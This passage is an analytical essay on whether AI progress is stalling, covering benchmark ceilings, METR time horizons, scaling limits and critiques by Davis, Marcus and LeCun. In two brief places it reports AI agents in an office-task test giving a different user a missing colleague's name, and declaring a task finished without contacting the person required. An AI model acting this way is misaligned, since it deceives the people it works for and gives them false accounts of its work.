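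The results on the three repeated problems show how quickly individual weaknesses were disappearing. The o1 preview had solved one about a pendulum except for a reversed sign, and had been nowhere close on one about rotating a cube. All three newer variants solved both, but none solved the third, which concerns a satellite in orbit over the poles. At 1 p.m. the satellite is directly above a point at 40 degrees north, heading south, and the problem is to find when it will next cross the plane that contains that circle of latitude.

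The two positions are far apart, although they sound the same. The plane of the 40th parallel lies about 4,100 km north of the Earth's centre. The satellite is about 30,400 km from the centre, so when it is directly above the 40th parallel, it is about 19,600 km north of the centre. It reaches the plane 79 minutes later, so the answer is 2:19 p.m. The models treated the two positions as one, and which one they used depended on how Davis worded the question.

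Davis found another failure more striking. In this problem, two regions lie side by side, some distance apart. One line cuts both in half. A second line has a third of the left region and three-quarters of the right region below it. The second line must pass lower than the first on the left and higher on the right, so the two lines must cross somewhere between the far edges of the regions. A quick sketch makes this fairly obvious, but all three models answered that the lines could cross anywhere.

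### How the criticisms of 2024 and 2025 have aged

Davis remained skeptical. In January 2025 he and his frequent co-author, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, argued in *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later* that developers could fix any one example of a common-sense failure, but that new examples kept coming because nobody had found a robust solution. They cited the spatial errors of the o1 preview and physically odd clips of people blowing out candles and tearing paper from Sora, OpenAI's video generator.

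They also cited a test that gave 175 office tasks to AI agents, systems that carry out work with software tools. The best agent completed 24% of the tasks. Another could not find the colleague it needed on the company's chat system, so it gave a different user that colleague's name.

Davis's own results five months later bear on the claim that new examples kept coming. He still found errors, and the satellite problem remained unsolved after two generations of models. But he now thought it would be "laborious" to assemble a large collection of problems at that level that the best model got wrong. Easy counterexamples were becoming scarce, at least in mathematics. Mathematics problems have clear answers, though, and success on them does not show that a model could run a household robot, one of the uses Marcus and Davis had in mind. The evidence on video and agents comes from 2024 systems and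 does not show how 2026 systems perform.

Davis's judgement of FunSearch, a research method from Google DeepMind, became outdated sooner. FunSearch had a language model write variations on a computer program, ran each one, and used the highest-scoring ones as starting points for the next round. It found some new solutions to difficult mathematical problems. Davis (2024), in *Using a large language model to generate program mutations*, called the excitement about FunSearch unwarranted and did not find the technique "particularly promising" compared with other uses of AI in mathematical research.

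In May 2025 Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve, a successor to FunSearch based on the same idea. It pairs language models with automated evaluators (Google DeepMind, *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). FunSearch had succeeded on four mathematical problems. In *Some comments on AlphaEvolve*, Davis (2025) counted thirteen for the new system, as well as variants of matrix multiplication and a handful of practical problems at Google.

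The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best high-school students, is another example. In his undated poem *AI and the International Mathematical Olympiad*, Davis pointed out that AI programs could not start until a person had translated the problems into the programs' notation. He called the programs "not a patch on human beings" and declined to guess whether that would last for ever, for a century, or for less than a decade.

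In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each scored 35 points out of 42 at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), enough for a gold medal. The software developer Simon Willison noted that DeepMind's system no longer needed the problems translated by hand and finished within the contest's time limit, while the company's earlier systems had taken up to three days on some problems. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Davis and Marcus called the results impressive but found their importance much harder to judge, partly because the companies had disclosed so little about their methods.

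That essay is the newest entry in a February 2026 copy of Davis's list *Writings for a general audience*. The newest entry in a May 2026 copy of his other list, *Surveys and commentary*, dates from May 2025. The latest views on both lists therefore predate the models of 2026.

### Failed extrapolation or expected breakthrough?

Davis expected no radical change without a conceptual breakthrough, but radical change has since occurred. One reading is that scale and general-purpose learning ended the plateaus, so his extrapolation was wrong. The other is that deep learning was the breakthrough he had allowed for, so his extrapolation did not apply because it assumed there would be none.

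The first reading has a good deal of support. The language models that succeeded on Winograd schemas kept getting larger. RoBERTa, which reached 90.1%, had essentially the same design as BERT but was trained for longer on more text, although the extra WinoGrande examples also helped. Neural networks and the idea of learning from large collections of text were both decades old in 2012. In his 2022 essay, Davis says that this idea of learning from text won out over hand-written logic in about 2000, and that he had not anticipated this at all. He also says that all the recent successes in language and vision depended on the mass of material on the web.

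But simply enlarging the programs of 2012 would probably not have been enough. Neural networks built for the challenge without a pre-trained language model scored between 53% and 62% on the full set of sentences, while most systems that started from a language model passed 70%. Kocijan and colleagues, Davis among them, call the arrival of deep learning trained on big data a "second revolution" in the field. There are therefore reasons to call it a breakthrough besides wanting to save a forecast after the fact.

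The most likely explanation is that progress took both a breakthrough and scale. Pre-training used existing ingredients in a new way, and it worked well only with a great deal of text and computing power. Once researchers had it, scale and incremental work raised scores most of the way to human level. Davis was right that the methods of 2012 were not on course to solve these problems, but he was wrong to treat breakthroughs and scale as separate, because the breakthrough was a method that made scale useful.

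No singularity has occurred, so events have not contradicted Davis's conclusion so far. The "couple of decades" for which he declined to predict either way run until about 2032. His forecast could still prove right for other reasons, but the plateaus he described are no longer a good reason to expect that.

If scale broke the old plateaus, a forecaster looking at a score that is flat today should find out whether computing power and data grew while it stayed flat, and how much more of each is coming. If a new idea broke them, the flat score reflects only current methods, and the forecaster has to estimate how often such ideas come along. Davis saw no way to make that estimate. His caution was reasonable, but it left his forecast without a probability for the event that mattered most, the arrival of a new idea. The first clear sign of one came within months of his writing the essay.

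## How to tell a plateau from a pause or a full scale

A test score may stop rising because systems have reached the maximum, because researchers have exhausted one method, because money or computing power has stopped growing, or because no possible system could do better. All four look the same on a graph but justify very different forecasts. If systems have reached the maximum score, a harder test would show that progress had continued, whereas a limit on ability would apply to every later system too.

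### Four causes of a flat line

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems marked by automated tests, reached its practical limit well below 100%. In February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed. The tests rejected correct solutions in at least 59.4% of them, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). That is about 82 problems, so a model that solved all 500 correctly might score only 84%. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems, which can raise their scores. Scores levelling off at around 80% would therefore be poor evidence that models had stopped getting better at programming. The most direct way to check whether a benchmark has reached its limit is to read the failed problems, as OpenAI did.

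Progress on Winograd schemas stalled when one method was exhausted. Neural networks built for the schemas scored at most 62%, far below people, until researchers switched to pre-trained language models. Human scores had already shown that better performance was possible, but nobody could tell from the graph which method would achieve it.

Progress can also pause because funding dries up. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning survey of the field, *Artificial Intelligence: A General Survey*, for the body that funded British science, and AI research at most British universities then lost its public funding. If those universities produced few results in the following years, that would be weak evidence about how hard the problems were. Plotting scores against spending or compute, instead of date, helps to reveal such a pause. Progress can also seem to pause when a company holds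 back a finished model. OpenAI abandoned its planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, and a graph of public models does not show what an unreleased one can do.

Real limits are easiest to prove in games. In any chess position, at least one move leads to the best possible outcome, so no player can do better than to choose such a move every time. Most other abilities have no known equivalent of perfect play, and a flat line alone doesn't prove that one exists.

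### Steady progress that looks like a plateau

Suppose a program gets 40% of the answers on a test wrong, and each year its developers halve the errors. The last column gives its score on a flawed version of the test, in which correct answers to 5% of the questions are always marked wrong.

| Year | Errors | Accuracy | Gain in accuracy | Score on the flawed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | – | 57% |
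| 1 | 20% | 80% | 20 points | 76% |
| 2 | 10% | 90% | 10 points | 85.5% |
| 3 | 5% | 95% | 5 points | 90.3% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 2.5 points | 92.6% |

Progress measured by errors shows no slowdown, but someone who follows accuracy sees the yearly gain shrink from 20 points to 2.5 and may well diagnose a plateau. The small late gains can matter a great deal in practice. If a job has 20 steps and any mistake ruins it, a program with a 5% error rate per step finishes the job 36% of the time, and one with a 2.5% rate finishes it 60% of the time.

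On the flawed test, even someone who tracks the error rate would miss the program's steady progress. Apparent errors fall by nearly half in the first year, from 43% to 24%, but by only about a quarter in the last, from 9.7% to 7.4%. The program is still improving at the same rate, but the faulty items make up a growing share of its failures.

### Several S-curves in a row

A single method often follows an S-shaped curve. Results improve slowly while researchers learn to use it, then quickly, and then hardly at all. Suppose one method levels off when some measure of ability reaches 10, a second takes over and levels off at 100, and a third at 1,000. Each looks like a plateau near its end. Across all three, however, ability grows tenfold with each method, which is roughly exponential growth if the methods arrive at regular intervals. If the ceilings were 10, 20 and 30 instead, the overall growth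 would look like a straight line.

The smooth trend therefore depends on new methods arriving on time and multiplying the gains from old ones. A long run of such methods is some evidence that more will come, but the curve for any one method gives no information about the next.

It is also hard to tell from the early part of an S-curve where it will level off. Take two curves that start at 1 and at first double every year, one of which will level off at 100 and the other at 10,000. After three years they stand at about 7.5 and 8.0, a difference that ordinary measurement error could hide. Small differences in the early points would therefore produce very different estimates of the ceiling. METR gives this as a reason for not fitting an S-curve to its own data in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

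### Felten's chess argument

In January 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten used chess to question Good's argument in a series of posts for CITP, Princeton's centre for technology policy. Chess players have Elo ratings based on their results against one another. A player rated 100 Elo points above an opponent should take 64% of the game points. Felten showed that the ratings of chess programs had risen in almost a straight line for more than 30 years, while computing power and the performance of algorithms had both grown exponentially.

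Felten then asked what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess. Multiplying the designer's intelligence by ten would add only a fixed amount to its design performance, so intelligence would grow at a rate proportional to its own logarithm. A machine with an intelligence of 10 might then improve by one unit a year, one with 1,000 by three units, and one with a million by six. The loop would keep running, but growth would be barely faster than a straight line. Felten granted that nobody can be sure machine design works this way, but he found it very plausible based on his knowledge of complexity theory, the study of how much more computers can achieve with more resources.

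Some readers objected that linear growth in Elo is really exponential growth in quality. Felten responded in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3* (2018) by defining an alternative rating, ExpElo, which is the exponential of Elo. Elo predicts results from the difference between two ratings and ExpElo from their ratio, but they give the same prediction for every game. Computer ratings had been rising by about 50 Elo points a year, or 1,500 points in 30 years. On a scale that multiplies by ten for every 400 Elo points, this is a rise of about 5,600-fold.

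Felten preferred Elo because chess officials had adopted it long before the debate about AI, and because the US Chess Federation divides players into classes of equal width in Elo points. Those are good reasons to use it for ranking players, but they have little bearing on what a stronger player could do with the extra strength, which is what matters for the comparison with machine design.

He also expected chess programs to level off within a few years on either scale. A player who makes a mistake on 1% of moves plays about half of their 50-move games perfectly. Against a perfect opponent, they would draw those games and so score at least a quarter of the points, which puts them at most 200 Elo points below perfection. Research on error rates by the computer scientist Ken Regan suggested that perfect play would be rated around 3,600, when the best programs were at 3,400 to 3,500. A correspondence-chess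 master replied in the comments that a new program's results cast doubt on this, and proposed testing programs on endgames with seven pieces or fewer. Such a test would give much better evidence of a limit than flat ratings do, because computers have already worked out the perfect moves for those endgames.

### Which scale matters for a singularity

The problem extends well beyond chess. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that nobody has a scale for AI ability on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. Without such a scale, researchers can often say which of two models is better, but there is no definite answer to how much better it is or, strictly, to whether ability is growing exponentially.

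Dates partly avoid this problem, because the units chosen for ability don't change when something happened. For an intelligence explosion, the relevant measure is how long each round of improvement takes, or how much useful research a system can do in a month. If AI systems designed a series of successors, each clearly better than the last, in twelve months, then six, then three, that would be alarming whether the improvements were called equal steps or doublings. If every round took twelve months, plotting ability on an exponential scale would make the graph steeper, but the next system would still take twelve months.

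A literal singularity is harder to create or remove by changing the scale. If a quantity goes to infinity on a certain date, so does its logarithm. A percentage score, however, would hide the singularity, because a system of unlimited ability would appear on an ordinary test as a line that flattened just below 100%.

### Benchmark scores up to December 2026

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems. ARC-AGI is a family of puzzle tests designed by the AI researcher François Chollet. ARC-AGI-2 uses visual puzzles, and ARC-AGI-3 uses small interactive games in which the system isn't given the rules or the goal.

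| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | about 5% (July 2025, 50 problems) | 97.6% (September 2026, 43 problems) |
| ARC-AGI-2, winning contest entry | 24.03% (2025) | 91.25% (2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, no special adapter | below 1% (March 2026) | 62.7% (September 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3, provider adapter | 99.9% (September 2026) | 100% (December 2026) |

The two FrontierMath figures come from different sets of problems. Epoch AI released a corrected version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems (*FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*). The errors cannot explain the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, the best model at launch would have solved fewer than one in ten of the others. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the new score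 and that Epoch AI then declared the tier full.

The ARC-AGI-2 scores come from a contest on a private set of puzzles, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the 2026 results. Contestants build specialised systems and run them under strict compute limits, so the rise from 24% to 91% shows how fast methods for these puzzles improved, and may not apply to general-purpose models. The test's designers checked that people could solve the puzzles. Between two and ten members of the public tried each one and at least two solved it, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), so a typical person might score well below 100%.

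Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information to a model and carries out its actions. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% at the benchmark's launch in March 2026, when ARC Prize gave them all the same instructions and no custom harness. In July, OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6's score tripled, with no change to the model, once the harness let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long records of play.

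GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes a model saves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the cost as $26,000. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.9% with the provider adapter, which preserves its reasoning. By December a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had reached 100% with an adapter. The 62.7% is the fairer figure to compare with the March score, because using 99.9% would mix progress in models with a change of harness. The gain over those six months is still enormous.

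The adapter scores also illustrate a full scale. The scoring rules compare a system's number of actions with a human's but give no extra credit for using fewer. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than people did, on average, so a model that used half as many actions as Astra could hardly score higher.

A steep rise on a benchmark can exaggerate general progress. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* that developers train models to do well on popular benchmarks. He said they pay for large amounts of new practice material that closely resembles the test, and that scores soar once they judge a test to be within reach. He concluded in 2025 that AI was still improving in the areas people measured, but not accelerating. His account fits benchmarks on which scores go from nearly zero to nearly full marks in about a year.

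### The ECI's points per year

The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids some of these problems because harder tests can be added as scores on older ones approach the maximum. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose roughly 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. Its September 2026 update puts the rise since September 2024 at 14 points a year. The best score went from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra thirteen months later, or about 16 points a year. The public record therefore shows one change of pace in 2024 and a fairly steady rise since.

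Anthropic's own version of the index is evidence against a steady pace, at least inside that company. In November 2026 METR published an assessment based on Anthropic's internal data. According to the extract in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research.

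The two findings can both be true, because Anthropic's data include models that it has not released. The blogger thezvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that public models alone could be read as showing one jump in the spring of 2026 and otherwise no change of pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's own caveats that the index favours tasks that are easy to check and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later acceleration look larger. Outsiders also have limited means of checking the result, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

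### When time horizons outgrow their tasks

To estimate a time horizon, METR pays skilled people to attempt its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's success to the human time. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An agent's success rate can still vary widely among tasks of about that length. GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that took people 90 minutes to three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

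METR found that an exponential curve fitted the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. According to *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the horizon doubled slightly less than twice a year in the years to 2025. By November 2026 the usual figure was a doubling every four months.

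However, the same proportional increase in the time a task takes humans can add different amounts of difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty hardly increases between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Steadily improving models would appear to advance quickly up to 30 minutes and then slow down. By the end of 2025 the best models were well beyond that range, at about five hours, so the small increase in difficulty within it cannot explain their gains since then.

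The more serious problem is that the tasks have become too easy for the models. If a model succeeds at nearly all of them, there are too few failures to estimate the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

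In November METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), by Kinniment, Shetty and their colleagues at METR, reports both rapid improvement and growing difficulty of measurement. The exponential trend continued for some abilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review. Models did worse on work that required judgement. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

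Records of real work give shorter horizons too. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in practice, and that the gap is widening. He may be right about the gap, but the success rate at OpenAI doubled in seven months, so these records don't show a plateau either.

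### No general plateau, and an uncertain acceleration

There was no general plateau in late 2026 on tasks with clear, checkable answers. Where scores had stopped rising, it was usually because models were already scoring at or near the maximum. Progress could still stall later, since a method can improve quickly until shortly before it reaches its limit.

Progress on the ECI was faster after early 2024 than before. A further acceleration in 2025–26 is less certain, because the public index rose at a nearly constant rate and the best evidence for a speed-up comes from one company's partly secret data. That evidence deserves weight because METR examined it from inside the company, but a doubling of pace within one year could be a single step up or the start of a continuing rise. Telling them apart would take several more years of scores, or direct evidence that each round of improvement was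 taking less time than the one before.

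## Arguments that present methods will stall short of human ability

AI had not reached a general plateau by late 2026, but it could still be approaching one. Some arguments for expecting a plateau are based on inputs becoming scarce. Others are based on work that no program can grade, or on abilities that language models may lack at any size.

### The cost of the next gain

Language models improve fairly predictably as developers give them more adjustable numbers, more text and more compute. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment for policymakers from February 2026, these laws have held while models grew about a millionfold. They also imply that costs will rise steeply, because each further gain of similar size requires multiplying the compute again. If one step takes ten times the compute of today's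 model, the next takes a hundred times.

A model can also improve as scaling laws predict and still disappoint commercially. OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvement roughly matched those predictions.

The table shows how fast the inputs to the largest training runs have grown and where limits might appear. All the figures except the range of dates for text come from the same report and from *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a study for the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. The range of dates is an Epoch AI estimate that appears in Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*.

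| Input | Recent growth per year | Projected limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | about 5 times | chip supply allows 100,000 times GPT-4's compute by 2030, and the current trend needs 10,000 times |
| Training data | about 2.5 times | good public text runs out between 2026 and 2032 |
| Electric power | 2.3 times | starts to slow growth around 2030 |
| Cost of compute | 2.8 times | depends on revenue and investors |

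Estimates of the supply of text vary widely. Epoch AI estimates about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), while the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text. The difference matters less than it seems, because when training data grows 2.5-fold a year, a supply thirty times larger lasts less than four years longer.

On current trends, the largest training run of 2030 would need 4 to 16 gigawatts of power, and planned construction in the United States could probably support about 10. Money may be the tighter limit. A leading training run cost about $500 million in compute when the report appeared. If that cost multiplies by 2.8 each year, it will reach about $31 billion after four years and $1.9 trillion after eight. Companies could perhaps afford $31 billion if AI earned enough, but they could hardly afford $1.9 trillion.

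Developers have several ways to get more from scarce inputs. They can train on images and video, though a frame of video conveys less than a paragraph of text. They can also use synthetic data, which AI models generate, or find better methods. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it did better on a range of tests.

Better methods would sustain some progress even if compute stopped growing. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and better methods make each unit three times as effective, so that effective compute grows 15-fold. If compute then stopped growing, effective compute would still triple each year. Since equal multiples of effective compute bring similar gains, progress would continue at about 40% of its former speed (log 3 / log 15). Estimates of the yearly gain from better methods range from twofold to sixfold, which would put progress at 30% to 53% of its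 former speed.

This calculation assumes that researchers would keep finding better methods without ever-larger computers, which Hobbs and colleagues treat as an open question. Even so, scarce inputs are a much better reason to expect a slowdown from about 2030 than a lasting stop. By September 2026, no such scarcity had visibly slowed the rise of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

### Work without an answer key

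Reinforcement learning gets around the shortage of human-written text in some subjects. The model writes many attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps in the successful attempts more likely. This method suits mathematics and programming because answers are easy to check. Nobody can write a comparable checker for a business strategy or the choice of a research question.

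The same difficulty affects synthetic data. In mathematics, a checker can discard a model's wrong solutions before the next model learns from them. But in strategic planning or creative writing, errors may stay in the data and accumulate with each generation of models, a process researchers call model collapse.

Hobbs and colleagues therefore expect progress to be fastest where answers are easy to verify. They also cite evidence that gains from reinforcement learning carry over to other subjects less well than gains from pre-training. Nathan Lambert made a related argument in Interconnects in 2025. The systems that surpassed people by the widest margin, such as the Go program AlphaGo, trained in environments that contained only the game. AI research and software engineering are not self-contained in this way, and Lambert expected reinforcement learning to spread to new kinds of work slowly,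 much as robotics has progressed.

One reply is that a second model could mark the answers wherever judging an answer is easier than producing one, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this approach as largely theoretical. Lambert thought language models were not much better than people at comparing answers. That might limit how far such training could push a model beyond human level, but it would not stop a model from reaching that level. Another reply is that habits learned on checkable problems, such as planning and looking for one's own mistakes, might also help with a legal argument. Most of the published evidence on this concerned mathematics and programming, so it could not settle whether the habits carry over to other kinds of work.

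METR's results from November 2026 fit the verification argument fairly well, since models did worse on work that required judgement than on tasks with checkable answers. But models can do worse on hard-to-check work and still improve at it steadily. If they reach each level of judgement a year or two after the matching level in programming, their judgement is only lagging. In a stall, scores on judgement would stay flat through several generations of models while scores on checkable work kept rising.

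### Ord and Epoch AI on the price of reasoning

Even where checking is easy, further gains from reinforcement learning may require too much compute. Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) compares two graphs that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Both show how scores on AIME, a school mathematics contest, rise as compute increases 100-fold. Letting the finished model reason for longer raised its score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%.

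The second line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. Ord concluded that raising a score from 20% to 80% takes about 10,000 times the compute through reinforcement learning, compared with 100 times through longer reasoning. Scores for OpenAI's next model, o3, roughly confirmed this, rising from 26% to 88% as training compute increased 10,000-fold.

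Part of the reason is that the model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. In pre-training it gets a correction for every word it predicts, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the final answer was right. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning yields less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of compute as pre-training.

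Such poor returns were acceptable while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total training compute by only about 9% if it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if the two start equal. Ord estimated in November 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling their total training costs. Another millionfold increase would cost a million times as much. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability before "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". After that, further gains would come mainly from longer reasoning, which costs money every time someone uses the model.

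Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that the hardest new tasks need long and expensive reasoning but disputes Ord's other conclusions. Ord's 10,000-fold figure rests on slopes read from a few points. OpenAI had removed the compute figures from the original graphs, although Ord also used a later version that gives relative amounts. In smaller experiments, one training method produced gains more than twice as steep as another. If a change of method also doubled the slope for the largest models, Ord's 10,000-fold figure would shrink to 100-fold.

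Epoch AI also argues that the cost of any given ability falls quickly. To reach about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. The cost fell less, about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI roughly estimates that costs generally fall five- to tenfold a year, so a task that cost $50,000 might cost $500 two years later. It warns that benchmarks may exaggerate the trend, because small models trained to imitate large ones do disproportionately well on them and tend to be brittle.

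The two arguments partly concern different things, since falling prices apply to abilities that models already have, while Ord is mainly concerned with the cost of new ones. Whether progress plateaus depends mainly on whether anyone can afford the first use of a new ability, and $50,000 is a modest price for a valuable piece of research. The limit Ord predicted had not produced a visible stall by September 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how much of the progress since his paper came from more reinforcement learning and how much from better methods, because companies keep those figures secret.

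### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and a pioneer of convolutional networks, said in a September 2026 lecture that language models were not a viable path to human-like intelligence (Alliancy, *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine*, 2026). He has left Meta to build "world models", AI intended to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. These models learn an internal representation of their surroundings and use it to anticipate what will happen. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that his new company, AMI, raised about $1 billion.

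LeCun supports this by comparing how much data a language model and a four-year-old take in. Kiến Thức's *“Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người* gives his figures. A typical model learns from about 20 trillion tokens of 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about 2 megabytes a second through the eyes, or about 115 terabytes.

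The comparison does not establish much. LeCun has elsewhere given a figure of 30 trillion tokens, which raises the model's total to 90 terabytes, close to the child's. Bytes are also a poor measure of what a learner gains, because what a child sees changes little from one second to the next. People blind from birth receive far less visual data and still learn how the physical world works. The child's advantage may come from acting on things and seeing what happens. The chapter on robots in a report for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025) says that common sense can come only from interaction and that passively watching video does not teach an agent how to act. If so, a world model trained only on video would have the same weakness as a language model.

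LeCun also argues that language models cannot plan, because they predict words instead of states of the world. *From Tokens to States* (2026) replies that this confuses a model's output with what the model represents internally. OthelloGPT, for example, is a language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, yet researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal numbers. Predicting symbols can therefore produce a model of what the symbols describe. However, a list of Othello moves completely determines the position, whereas a written description of a real place, such as a kitchen, leaves out nearly everything in it.

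Recent results count against LeCun's further claim that language models retrieve what they have stored but do not invent solutions. A new and useful result would refute it, and AlphaEvolve produced several in 2025. He could reply that the invention came from the surrounding program, which tested thousands of candidates, but he would then be conceding that a language model can be a main component of an inventive system. GPT-6 Astra's score of 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires a system to work out the rules of unfamiliar games, is also hard to explain as retrieval.

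His case is stronger for physical work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes robots that can follow an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" in an unfamiliar but controlled setting, yet cope poorly with odd shapes and unexpected events.

His main claim, that merely enlarging language models will not produce human-level AI, is difficult to test because current systems also use reinforcement learning, images and software tools. If every such addition counts as abandoning language models, no result could prove him wrong. A fairer test would be whether a robot built around a language model could learn to work in an unfamiliar kitchen about as quickly as a teenager.

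### Marcus on reliability

Gary Marcus argues that language models lack a reliable grasp of objects, people and places that persist over time, and so make mistakes that no competent person would. Marcus and Davis predicted in January 2025 that AI agents would not work well without major progress on common sense, which might require "wholesale revisions" in how researchers approach AI. In one of their examples, an agent had to write its answers in a ".docx" file but filled it with plain text instead of creating a Word document. In another, an agent asked whom it should meet next, received a name, and declared the task finished without contacting that person.

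The prediction would be false if agents did ordinary office work reliably without such revisions. The results from 2026 are mixed. In October, OpenAI's research agents still failed at more than half of two- to four-hour tasks, a failure rate that would be unacceptable in an employee. But their success rate had doubled since March, and they still relied on language models.

Time horizons give a more precise estimate of the problem. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best systems of 2025 succeeded at about half of software tasks that take people just over two hours, and 80% of those that take about 25 minutes. The table extends these figures to higher success rates, using GPT-5's exact horizon of 137 minutes and assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length.

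| Success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes |
| 95% | about 4 minutes |
| 99% | about 30 seconds |

The last two rows are rough extrapolations. The report also says that models with a 50% horizon of 2.5 hours succeed less than 25% of the time on four-hour tasks, but this curve gives about 40%, so the real relationship is more complicated than the curve suggests. Still, a system that seems able to do a morning's work could be highly reliable only on very short tasks.

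However, a gap of this kind need not be permanent. The 80% horizon had been doubling about every seven months. At that rate, it would grow from 25 minutes to 137 in about 17 months, or in about ten months at the four-month doubling time usual by late 2026. The 99% horizon would take nearly five years to reach 137 minutes at the slower rate and less than three at the faster one. At these rates, unreliability would delay the replacement of human workers by a few years at each level of difficulty. Marcus would be right about a lasting barrier only if the horizons at high success rates stopped growing while the 50% horizon continued to rise.

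Part of the gap also comes from tasks that a model fails every time, as METR found with GPT-5. Checking the model's work or running it again would not help with those tasks.

### Learning from experience

A new employee gets better at a job over months, but a language model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. It can use experience from earlier work only if a record of it is in the input. Developers compensate with very long inputs and with notes that the system writes and looks up later. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, the AAAI panel counted continuous learning and human-like memory of past events among the abilities current systems lack.

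Lambert agreed that developers had not yet solved the problem of updating a model while people use it, but he was confident that they would. He thought it was probably feasible already and that the main difficulty was releasing and controlling such a model, because developers who keep training a model in use have no time for the usual safety training.

GPT-5.6's score on ARC-AGI-3 tripled when it kept its earlier reasoning, which suggests that notes may also help more than critics expect. But it kept that reasoning only within a single game, whereas an employee's experience builds up over years and changes how they approach new problems. A system would refute the claim that present methods cannot learn this way if it improved over six months in the same job, without its developer retraining it, and kept the improvement when its duties changed. No result described here, up to late 2026, tests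 this, so the objection has held up better than LeCun's claim about invention.

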